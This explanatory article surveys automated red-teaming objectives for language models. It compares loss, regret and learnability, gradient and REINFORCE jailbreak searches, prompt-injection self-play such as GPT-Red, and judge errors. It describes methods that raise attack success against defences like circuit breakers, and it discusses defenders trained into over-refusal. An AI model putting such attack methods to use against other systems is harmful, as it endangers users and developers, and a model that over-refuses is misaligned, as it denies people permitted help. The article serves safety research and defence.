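# Objectives for automated red-teaming: maximising loss or seeking prompts where the model could do better

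## How automated red-teaming works and what it can be told to look for

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out where it fails, on behalf of the people who build it or rely on it. With language models, the attack is usually text, such as a question, a long conversation, or an instruction hidden in a web page that the model will read. People did this by hand at first and still do. Automated red-teaming uses a program, often a second language model, that can write hundreds of thousands of test prompts and keep those on which the model being tested does badly.

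The program needs an objective, which is a rule for telling good finds from poor ones. The objective largely determines what the search returns. The simplest objective rewards every failure, including those that no response could avoid. For example, if a prompt contains two contradictory instructions, any response breaks one of them, and the failure gives a developer nothing to fix. Other objectives therefore reward only failures where a better response was possible, or where the model could learn to give one.

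### The loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, describes an early version of the method. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier that the team had trained to detect offensive text checked the replies. The program that writes the prompts is called the attacker, the model under test is the target model, and whatever scores the reply is the judge.

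The simplest form of automated red-teaming generates many prompts and keeps the ones that worked. It becomes a loop when the scores influence what the attacker writes next. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that a team at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia built to test guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a language model. Each round begins with four attack goals, each with a criterion for success. The attacker writes twelve candidate prompts per goal, 48 in all. Every prompt goes to the guarded system, and the judge gives the response a compliance score *c* between 0 and 1, where a low score means that the response violated the policy. Anything under 0.25 counts as a break. The attacker's reward is 1 − *c*. After the software removes near-duplicates, one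 training update makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that earned higher rewards than others for the same goal, and the next round starts from the updated attacker. If the guarded system returns nothing, or the judge's output is unreadable, the attempt is excluded from training so that an outage isn't counted as a successful attack.

The same loop can search for any sort of failure, including responses that are too permissive or too cautious, because only the judge has to change. Liu and colleagues list several judges that can be used. A language model can grade a response against a written policy. A plain text match can detect that the target has leaked its hidden instructions. A statistic computed across paraphrases of one question can reveal inconsistent service. For over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the target should have answered, checking whether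 the target refused is enough.

Feedback can guide the attacker without any training. *SecPO* (2026) concerns prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. The attacker sees a history of its recent attempts, the target's replies and their scores. The judge scores each attempt from 1 to 10, explains the score and suggests what to change. *Value Probes* (2026) extends the search to whole conversations. An auditor model pursues several branches of conversation, and each branch's score helps determine whether to continue it.

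The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the judge records a failure. Some experiments use the same name for the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. That share can rise but not fall as the attacker makes more attempts, so two published rates are comparable only if they count the same thing over the same number of attempts.

Both figures also include the judge's mistakes. Liu and colleagues collected cases in which their language-model judge wrongly credited the attacker with getting the target to break a particular policy. A reviewer can discard such a case from a finished list, but it does more damage inside a loop, where the false credit becomes a reward and can steer later prompts toward similar cases.

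### Fixed attackers and trained attackers

A fixed attacker is a model that has been instructed to attack but is otherwise unchanged. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary English describing a scenario or behaviour to investigate. An auditor agent then makes a plan, simulates users and tools, and talks with the target model over many turns. It can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy. The first public trial covered 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation.

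This approach is flexible because a researcher can change the objective by rewriting a paragraph, and so test a new hypothesis with minutes of work. But the attacker is only as good as the model behind it, a limit that Anthropic acknowledges, and its weights stay the same however many runs it completes.

The alternative is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that takes actions in an environment and observes the results. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average reward. In red-teaming, the agent is the attacker, its action is to write a prompt, and its policy assigns a probability to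 each prompt it might write. The target model also has a policy, which assigns a probability to each response it might give.

The reward comes from the judge. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) contains the standard formula, which in slightly different notation reads

R(x) = E[J(x, y)],

where x is the attacker's prompt, y is a response drawn from the target, J(x, y) is the judge's score for how bad that response is, and E denotes the average over the responses that the target might give. Training then pushes the attacker towards prompts with a high R(x). The formula contains no term for whether the target could have responded any better.

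Training an attacker can make it succeed far more often. Perez and colleagues first used an attacker guided only by a one-line prompt. It wrote 500,000 questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. They also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against the same chatbot, using the same classifier to identify offensive replies. That attacker got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but its questions were far less varied.

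Trained attackers are still preferred. Many of the strongest recent attackers for prompt injection were trained with reinforcement learning, according to the survey of related work in *AutoPI* (2026). The largest published example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained by self-play. In self-play, the attacker and the defenders (the target models, which here learn as well) train against each other at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure and nothing for an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise. A defender earns its reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes the task it was doing, because a defender rewarded for resistance alone could succeed by refusing to do anything.

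GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, so comparing the two comes close to isolating what the training added. Wallace and colleagues ran both on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge that people had also attempted. With a single attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers. It improved once it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten internal tasks about stealing data, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A capable attacker that can test its drafts on the target may well find the shallower failures without further training, but training seems to help with the harder ones.

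### What people do with the results

One purpose of red-teaming is to find the worst thing an attacker can get a system to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for testing safeguards against misuse this way. The plan would give the red team advantages that an outsider lacks, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a determined outsider might invest. For this purpose, a single working attack counts as a result, however many attempts failed before it.

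A developer may instead want to know how often a failure will occur once the public has the model, and an attack success rate is a poor guide to that. Perez and colleagues measured their 40% rate on questions from an attacker trained to cause trouble, and ordinary users do not write like that. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replays recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the reply in place of the old one. Over roughly 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts of how often bad behaviour would appear were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median. They were more accurate than forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts when the rate changed substantially. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and it keeps red-teaming for the rare and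 severe cases.

A service that will receive a million queries may get a one-in-a-million prompt that a small test would probably miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this risk statistically. It scores the prompts in a test set by how close they come to producing the bad behaviour, takes the ten highest, fits a line to how quickly prompts become rarer as scores rise, and extends the line to the larger number of queries. The forecast is reliable only if the same trend holds for prompts rarer than those tested.

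The remaining use of automated red-teaming is to produce training data. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training, the classic scheme, as an inner search for inputs that maximise the model's loss, nested within an outer step that changes the model to reduce its loss on those inputs. Shah and colleagues point out that the judge then both supplies the signal for correcting the model on the new inputs and helps choose which inputs are worth training on. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks for both training and testing. For one evaluation, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and held back the stronger half as a test.

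An impossible prompt does different amounts of harm in these settings. In a list of worst cases, it wastes a reviewer's time. If it turns up in real traffic, it belongs in an estimate of how often users will get a bad answer, whether or not the model is at fault. In training data, it is nearly useless because there is no better response for the model to learn.

### Loss, regret and learnability

If the target responds to the same prompt many times and the judge marks each response as a pass or a fail, the target's success rate *p* is the share of passes. The achievable rate *p*\* is the best success rate that a specified reference policy, such as a stronger model or the target after more training, could reach on that prompt.

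- **Loss** is 1 − *p*, the rate at which the target fails.
- **Regret** is *p*\* − *p*, the gap between what was achievable and what the target achieved.
- **Learnability** is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of the pass-or-fail result over repeated attempts, which is highest when the target succeeds half the time.

All of these objectives were in use before anyone applied them to prompts. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compares them as ways of choosing practice levels, such as mazes, for agents that learn to navigate. It notes that an adversary that simply minimises the agent's reward often produces levels with no solution, whereas regret gives such levels low priority because even an optimal agent fails on them. Learnability selects levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. The same definitions apply to red-teaming if a prompt replaces the maze and a target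 model replaces the agent.

Five example prompts, with invented numbers, show where the scores differ. Prompt A contains contradictory instructions, so no response can pass. Prompt B is solvable, but the target fails it every time. Prompt C is solvable and the target passes half the time. Prompt D asks for a label that somebody assigned by flipping a coin, so any guess is right half the time, regardless of skill. Prompt E is solvable and the target passes almost every time.

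| Prompt | Success rate *p* | Achievable rate *p*\* | Loss 1 − *p* | Regret *p*\* − *p* | Learnability *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contradictory instructions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: solvable, always failed | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C: solvable, half failed | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| D: label is a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| E: nearly mastered | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

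A and B have the same loss. An attacker rewarded for loss therefore gets the same reward for the fixable failure as for the impossible one, and if contradictions are easier to write, it will probably write those. C and D also have equal losses, at half the value of A and B.

Regret breaks both ties. B ranks first at 0.9, C follows at 0.45, and A and D drop to zero. Loss equals regret plus 1 − *p*\*, where 1 − *p*\* is the part of the failure that even the reference policy could not have avoided. That part makes up all of D's loss and none of E's. If *p*\* is 1 on every prompt, loss and regret are equal, so it doesn't matter which one the search maximises. But someone has to estimate *p*\* for each prompt. If the estimate for B were 0 instead of 0.9, B would look exactly like A and the search would pass over it.

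Learnability avoids that problem, since it needs only the target's own record of passes and fails. It equals loss multiplied by *p*, so a prompt on which the target never succeeds scores zero however large the loss. This removes A from the search, as it should, but also removes B. C and D both score 0.25, the highest possible value, because the target passes half the time on each, and the score doesn't distinguish a half-mastered skill from guessing a coin flip. How much the zero for B matters depends on the purpose. A model that learns only from its own successful attempts has no success on B to learn from yet, so leaving B out of its next batch of training data does little harm. But B is the prompt that a team looking for the worst fixable failure most needs to see.

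## Rewarding the attacker for every failure

The simplest objective for an attacker is to make the target do as badly as possible on average. Training then looks for the attacker policy π that maximises

L(π) = E[R(x)],

where x is a prompt drawn from π and R(x) is, as before, the average of the judge's score J(x, y) over the target's responses. If the judge only passes or fails each response, L is the target's average loss over the prompts that the attacker writes.

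An average can't exceed its largest term, so an attacker that has found the worst prompt maximises L by writing that prompt every time. *Active Attacks* (2025) warns that maximising a toxicity score alone pushes the attacker towards a few high-scoring kinds of prompt, and *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims for many varied attacks instead of one. Many methods therefore add a term that favours variety. They differ more in what they use for J, and that choice affects which failures the attacker learns to cause.

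### Harm scores from a judge

Perez and colleagues used a classifier's output as J. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to predict r, the probability that a reply is offensive, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The attacker's reward was −log(1 − r), which rises steeply as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the reward from 0.7 to 2.3, and raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the reward to 4.6. Any output without a question mark received a reward of −3, because the attacker was supposed to write questions.

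To stop the attacker from settling on a single question, the team added a penalty for drifting away from its original distribution of questions. With the lowest weight on this penalty, the questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". With the highest weight, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

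This approach needs no access to the inner workings of the target or the judge. Later judges often combine several scores. The attack reward in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) is

a · (c + d) / 200,

where a measures whether the response is on topic, c how harmful it is and d how detailed it is. Multiplying by a means that an off-topic response earns nothing, however harmful. But harm and detail are added together, so if each score runs to ten, a detailed, on-topic and entirely harmless response can still earn half the maximum. What the attacker maximises is then partly a measure of thoroughness.

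In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out a different weakness of general safety classifiers. Such a classifier may detect many kinds of bad output, but an attacker can collect its reward by eliciting just one of them, such as profanity. The classifier may also miss failures that its training data hardly covered, such as leaking data through a web link. The team, at NVIDIA, instead had a large language model write a rubric for each attack goal and a judge grade responses against it. The reward was lowest for output that contained no usable attack, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed, and high for one that worked. Training on these rewards made an attacker with 8 billion parameters more effective even on goals it had never trained on. The team scored attacks on those goals with separate detectors instead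 of the rubrics.

### Passing a gradient back through the judge

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets one number per attempt and must find by trial and error which changes to the prompt would raise it. An attacker with access to the weights of both the target and the judge can calculate this directly. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) sought to minimise the judge's probability that a response is safe. They calculated how that probability would change with each part of the prompt by working backwards through the judge and the target, keeping both fixed.

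Text comes in discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is no slope to follow from one token to another. The method therefore replaces each token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, usually with most of the weight on one entry. A small change in the weights then produces a small change in the safety score. After the search, the software takes the token with the most weight in each position and sends the resulting ordinary prompt to the target.

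Wichers and colleagues compared this with the reinforcement learning of Perez and colleagues, using a two-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA as the target. Each method produced 200 six-token prompts and was scored on the share that were distinct and drew a response labelled unsafe by a larger classifier not used in the search. Reinforcement learning scored 11%, the basic gradient method 33%, and a version with an extra term favouring realistic text 86%. Reinforcement learning scored low partly because it repeated prompts. Doubling its output from 200 prompts to 400 raised the number of distinct successful prompts only from 22 to 24.

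The classifier that guided the search had given the basic gradient method a much higher score, 71%. Following gradients through a classifier can find the classifier's mistakes as readily as the target model's. When the independent classifier was given the response without the prompt, the method's score fell to 12%, level with reinforcement learning, though the version with the realism term still reached 62%.

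The gradient prompts were also hard to read. Two of the researchers rated the reinforcement-learning prompts five out of five for coherence and the realism version 2.3. A developer looking for any weakness in its own model may not mind, but garbled six-token prompts are a poor guide to what users will type. Someone who can reach the target only through a public interface can't use the gradient method at all.

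### Why a compliant opening is a poor stand-in for harm

Many gradient attacks drop the judge altogether. The attacker chooses a compliant opening in advance, a few words that agree to a harmful request, and searches for the prompt x that maximises

P(opening | x).

This takes little compute, because the attacker can get the answer from the target's output probabilities without generating or grading a full response. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack from 2023 that changes the prompt one token at a time, normally works this way.

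But agreeing to a request is different from fulfilling it. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the search succeeded by its own measure. It found a prompt that gave the opening a probability of more than 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the response harmlessly.

The chance of a harmful response has two parts:

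P(harm | x) = P(opening | x) · P(harm | opening, x) + P(other | x) · P(harm | other, x),

where "other" means any response that begins differently. The search raises only the first factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt produces the opening 60% of the time, that 2% of those responses turn out harmful, and that no other response does. The total risk is 1.2%. A second prompt produces the opening only 5% of the time, but half of those responses are harmful, and so are 30% of the others. Its total risk is 31%. A search for the opening prefers the first prompt, although the second is about 26 times as likely to cause harm. Some of the harmful responses that Geisler and colleagues collected even began with a refusal and went on to supply the answer anyway.

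The missing property is called consistency. An objective is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An inconsistent objective can lead even a perfect search to a harmless prompt, and it also makes weak defences look good. A developer who trains a model never to begin with the usual compliant phrases will see the attack success rate fall, even if the model is no less likely to cause harm by other routes.

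Geisler and colleagues therefore returned to R(x), the expected harm of the responses the target would actually give. They estimated its gradient with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992. The target generates responses, the judge scores each one, and the search changes the prompt to make the more harmful responses more likely and the less harmful ones less likely. Each response's weight is its score minus the average score of the others. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the harmful one gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3. If all four score 0, every weight is 0 and the search has no gradient to follow, so the team added a small constant that keeps pushing the target away from its current responses.

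On 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the change raised attack success from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. Most of the GCG search was unchanged. Another target was a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own processing when harmful output is forming. Optimising for the fixed opening had succeeded against it only 2% of the time, which suggested a nearly solid defence, but optimising for expected harm succeeded 23% of the time. The rate reached 50% when the search started from harmful responses that the unprotected model had given, though that figure covers only requests on which the earlier attack had worked.

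The same judge guided the GCG search and counted its successes, so some of the gain could come from prompts that mislead that judge. A second attack in the same experiments, based on projected gradient descent, used different judges for the search and the count. Its success rate still rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be real, at least on these small models from 2023 and 2024.

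### Zero-sum self-play

In all of these searches the target stays the same. In zero-sum self-play it learns as well, and whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the game as

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(x, y)],

where π_A is the attacker's policy, π_D is the defender's, and r scores a response. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The attacker minimises r, which is the same as maximising loss with J = −r.

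Their system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model for both roles. A round goes as follows:

1. In the attacker's role, the model receives a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it as a more difficult prompt. Its reasoning stays hidden from the defender.
2. In the defender's role, the same model reasons privately and responds to the rewritten prompt.
3. A classifier labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, the response as harmful or harmless, and the response as a refusal or an answer.
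4. The software turns the labels into rewards for both roles and updates the shared weights, adjusting the two roles' rewards to a common scale separately so that one model can learn from opposing signals.

The rewards have four terms:

| Term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Gains if the response is harmless, loses if it is harmful | The reverse |
| Refusal | Gains by refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, loses otherwise | The reverse |
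| Format | Gains if the output separates reasoning from answer, loses otherwise | The same rule |
| Faithfulness | None | Gains if the rewritten prompt is still harmful or harmless like its seed, loses otherwise |

The refusal term penalises the defender for over-refusal. An attacker that starts from a harmless seed can win by making the request look suspicious enough that the defender refuses it. Without harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The faithfulness term keeps the attacker producing both harmful and harmless prompts. Only the harm and refusal terms are zero-sum.

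Liu, Jiang and colleagues analyse the idealised game, which omits the format and faithfulness terms. They prove that at any Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own policy alone, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

To prove this, suppose that the attacker and defender are in equilibrium and the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt x₀. The attacker could send x₀ every time and lower the average score to −1, the minimum. At equilibrium the attacker must already do at least that well, so the average must already be −1. But the defender could then raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair was not in equilibrium. This last step assumes that a bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. If a refusal could score as badly as an unsafe response, the defender could not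 count on improving its score by refusing.

The theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. "Safe" means safe according to the reward model, and, as the researchers acknowledge, the proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. The defender can also be useless at equilibrium. Suppose that no response to some harmful request can score above zero. If the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses everything, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They are therefore in equilibrium, even though the defender would also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe.

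Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat the extra reward terms as limits on which policies each side may use, and one limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. This rules out the useless defender, but also the refuse-everything policy that the proof uses as a fallback. For the theorem to hold under these limits, some permitted defender must be safe on every prompt, which is a plausible but additional assumption.

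The measured results are more modest than the theorem. The team trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmless. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest, they also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks for comparison. The table shows how often disguised harmful prompts succeeded, how often the model answered harmless prompts that looked harmful, and how often a grader preferred its ordinary answers to those of an OpenAI reference model.

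| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary chat examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play alone | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary chat examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play beat training on fixed attacks, but on its own it badly damaged the model's ordinary answers. Mixing in examples of normal conversation repaired the damage but reversed some of the safety gain. The side effects were larger for Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, but the model answered 93.6% of the harmless prompts, down from 98.4%, and its win rate dropped by about three points. A version of this model trained without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts.

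Attacks that adapt to the defender are a harder test. Training Qwen2.5-14B cut the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's reply, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. A defender at the theorem's equilibrium would have held both rates at zero. The training game gives each side a single turn, which may explain why it helped so little with longer conversations.

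Self-play also made the attacker's tactics more varied. When the team trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its prompts relied on one tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, presumably because the defender kept learning to resist whatever had just worked.

How refusals are scored strongly affects what a defender is trained to do. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler game, in which a judge scores each response from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4, and the defender's is 1 minus the attacker's reward. All 5,000 training goals were harmful, so a defender that refused every request would have earned the maximum. After training, one standard GCG attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 1.7% of the time, down from 85.2%. But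 the three models the team tested for over-refusal refused 24% to 25% of safe requests on the OR-Bench benchmark, compared with 28% to 36% for the other defences tested. The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how many of those refusals the training caused.

### GPT-Red

The self-play OpenAI used to train GPT-Red, published in July 2026, ran at a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues report that it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. Its definition of failure was also broader, because most of the defenders were agents in the middle of tasks such as searching the web, reading email or editing code.

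Each round begins with a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. The attacker may change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks then decide whether the attack is valid. If it is, the software inserts it into the defender's task and lets the defender continue. Both sides then learn from their rewards.

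The attacker gets no reward for an invalid attack, which rules out some easy wins. For example, when the attacker replaces an image that the defender needs, the new image must preserve the relevant facts so that the defender can still do the user's task. This requirement is a limited check that the defender could have succeeded, within an objective that otherwise rewards any failure.

The defender earns a reward only if it both resists the attack and finishes its task, so the game is usually not zero-sum. If the defender ignores the planted instruction but abandons the user's work, neither side achieves its goal.

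For attempts to extract forbidden content, the scoring is closer to a direct contest over harm. A rubric measures how close the response comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. Two filters exclude attacks whose success would mean little. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The other rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible user's conversation.

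Early runs with a single defender often ended with the attacker relying on a narrow class of strategies. Under L(π), an attacker that can reliably beat its only opponent gains nothing by looking for another strategy. Wallace and colleagues responded by adding many defenders, particularly ones that were strong against different kinds of attack. No single strategy then worked against all of them, and the attacker did better by probing each defender for its own weaknesses. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

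Letting the defenders learn also improved the attackers. Attackers trained against fixed defenders were good at beating those particular models, but were worse against new ones and more likely to repeat themselves. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. In a controlled comparison, defenders became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when they trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could test its drafts.

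OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. This guards against memorisation, because a model that had only memorised its training attacks would probably do badly on the stronger ones. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each broad area of work and left agentic coding out of this training entirely. By the end, GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out set.

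In a separate exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in an internal copy of the 2025 prompt-injection challenge, testing its drafts as it went. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This is compatible with the lower robustness figures on the held-out sets, because those sets included attacks selected for having worked before, while the exercise counted all of GPT-Red's new attempts. Robustness to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, one of GPT-Red's more effective discoveries, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

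These are large improvements, but GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. The figure of less than 4% shows that GPT-5.6 can resist GPT-Red in unfamiliar scenarios. It is weaker evidence about an attacker that learned differently. The best independent check is the set of attacks that people wrote for the 2025 challenge. The results, after a reviewer corrected a grading error, show that GPT-5.6 withstood all of them. However, those people wrote their attacks against older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

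Selecting the strongest attacks by success rate also favours attacks on scenarios that no response can pass, because the scenario is ambiguous or its grader is faulty. Every attack in such a scenario succeeds and ends up in the stronger half. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and errors in labels or rewards sometimes keep any model from reaching 100% on their evaluations. Some of GPT-5.6's remaining failures may therefore be ones that no model could have avoided.

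## Misleading prompts that loss maximisation selects, and the corrections used

Besides scenarios that no response can pass, a loss-maximising search returns responses that the judge scored wrongly, text that no user would write, and many copies of a single failure. Developers have corrections for all of these, but most corrections also discard some real failures.

### Prompts with no good response

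Prompts with no good response sometimes get into a test set by accident. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether coding models cheat on programming problems, includes an ambiguous problem with an incorrect test case. A correct program can fail that test, so a search for problems that the target fails could keep selecting this one however much the target improved. The problem was also hard for the language models that judged whether a solution was a cheat. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as cheating and missed no cheating that the researchers know of. On the ambiguous one, many judges missed what the benchmark counted as cheating, though the researchers call the case debatable.

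An attacker can also create ambiguous prompts as it learns. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam attacker against a fixed defender, the share of its rewritten requests that matched their seed requests in being harmful or harmless fell to roughly 60%. A harmful request that has been made milder but not harmless may have no clearly right response.

The usual correction is to check each prompt before rewarding it, as in the training of Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red. These checks take little effort when a program can test the condition, such as whether a file still contains the facts the user asked about. For an open-ended request, someone has to decide what counts as a fair test, and a strict rule will discard some hard prompts that a better model could handle.

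### Responses that the judge scores wrongly

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had produced none on a standard set of test prompts. But one of the paper's four main examples is an ordinary question about what a child can do for a parent. The model replied that children can't provide any support, and the toxicity classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The reply is odd and unhelpful but hardly toxic, and the other three examples are similar.

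In November 2026, Liu and colleagues, the Commonwealth Bank team, set out three requirements for a reward that an attacker will train on:

- **Informativeness:** stronger attacks earn more than weaker ones. If every attempt at a goal gets the same score, the training update has nothing to compare.
- **Reward validity:** a high reward reflects a confirmed failure of the guarded system and not a fault in the testing software.
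- **Goal integrity:** the success belongs to the goal that the attacker was pursuing.

In the runs the team audited, lapses in validity or goal integrity led to rewards without a confirmed violation of the intended policy. Possible causes include outages, filters that let everything through when they break, and refusals that the judge scores as successes.

The team illustrates a lapse in goal integrity with an invented case. The attacker's goal is to get a recipe for chocolate cake. The target instead gives out somebody's email address and phone number, and the judge records a success. Leaking the details is a real failure, but rewarding it teaches the attacker nothing about how to reach its goal.

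To find real cases, the team looked at the explanations its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had given for its verdicts and picked out 274 recorded successes where the explanation seemed to describe a failure other than the one the attacker was after. One of the researchers reviewed them and found that the attacker had missed its goal in all 274. Jev, a model that returns a verdict instead of written text, rejected 223 of them (81%). Because the team selected only suspected errors, the sample can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

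Switching to Jev would probably leave some real successes unrewarded. On a larger set of recorded attempts, it agreed with only 66.5% of Opus's success verdicts, though some of the rest may be Opus's errors. The team also trained Laya, a much smaller model, on Opus's verdicts. Laya then agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time and took a median of 27 milliseconds per verdict. But Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes too, and the team did not test it on the 274 cases.

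Checking the attacker's prompt can rule out other false successes. In one of the bank's tasks, the attacker must write text that contains a particular piece of personal information, such as a phone number, in a form that a detector misses. Leaving the number out would also get past the detector, so an attack without it earns nothing. The difficulty is recognising a number that the attacker has disguised. The team compared several checks on 800 attacker-written cases:

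| Check | Accepts an attack with the value missing | Rejects an attack with the value present | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-reading model plus text match | 5.0% | 19.0% | 320 ms |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3,600 ms |
| Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% | 180 ms |

The image-based check accepts few empty attacks but rejects almost a fifth of the valid ones, probably including many of the best-disguised ones. All these comparisons used stored examples, so they don't show how much better an attacker would become if it trained with a more accurate check.

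A mistaken judge does further damage when it also trains the target. Developers commonly train a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores its responses. If the reward model wrongly likes a harmful response, the target learns to give it. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, test both models at once. For each attack prompt, a helper model writes one harmful response and one safe one, and the reward model scores them. Meanwhile, a separate judge scores the target's own response from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful). The combination determines the repair:

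| Target's response | Reward model | What needs retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores harmful content highly | Reward model |
| Harmful | Scores harmful content low | Target |
| Harmful | Scores harmful content highly | Both |

The reward model has to be repaired before the target, because retraining the target against a faulty reward model would reinforce the fault. Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model and then the target, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. With 4,000 attack samples, this raised the share of safe responses on HarmBench from 75% to 95%. Repairing only the target, with 3,000 successful attacks, raised it to 86%. Repairing both with 2,000 samples raised it to 91%, so repairing the reward model seems to account for much of the difference.

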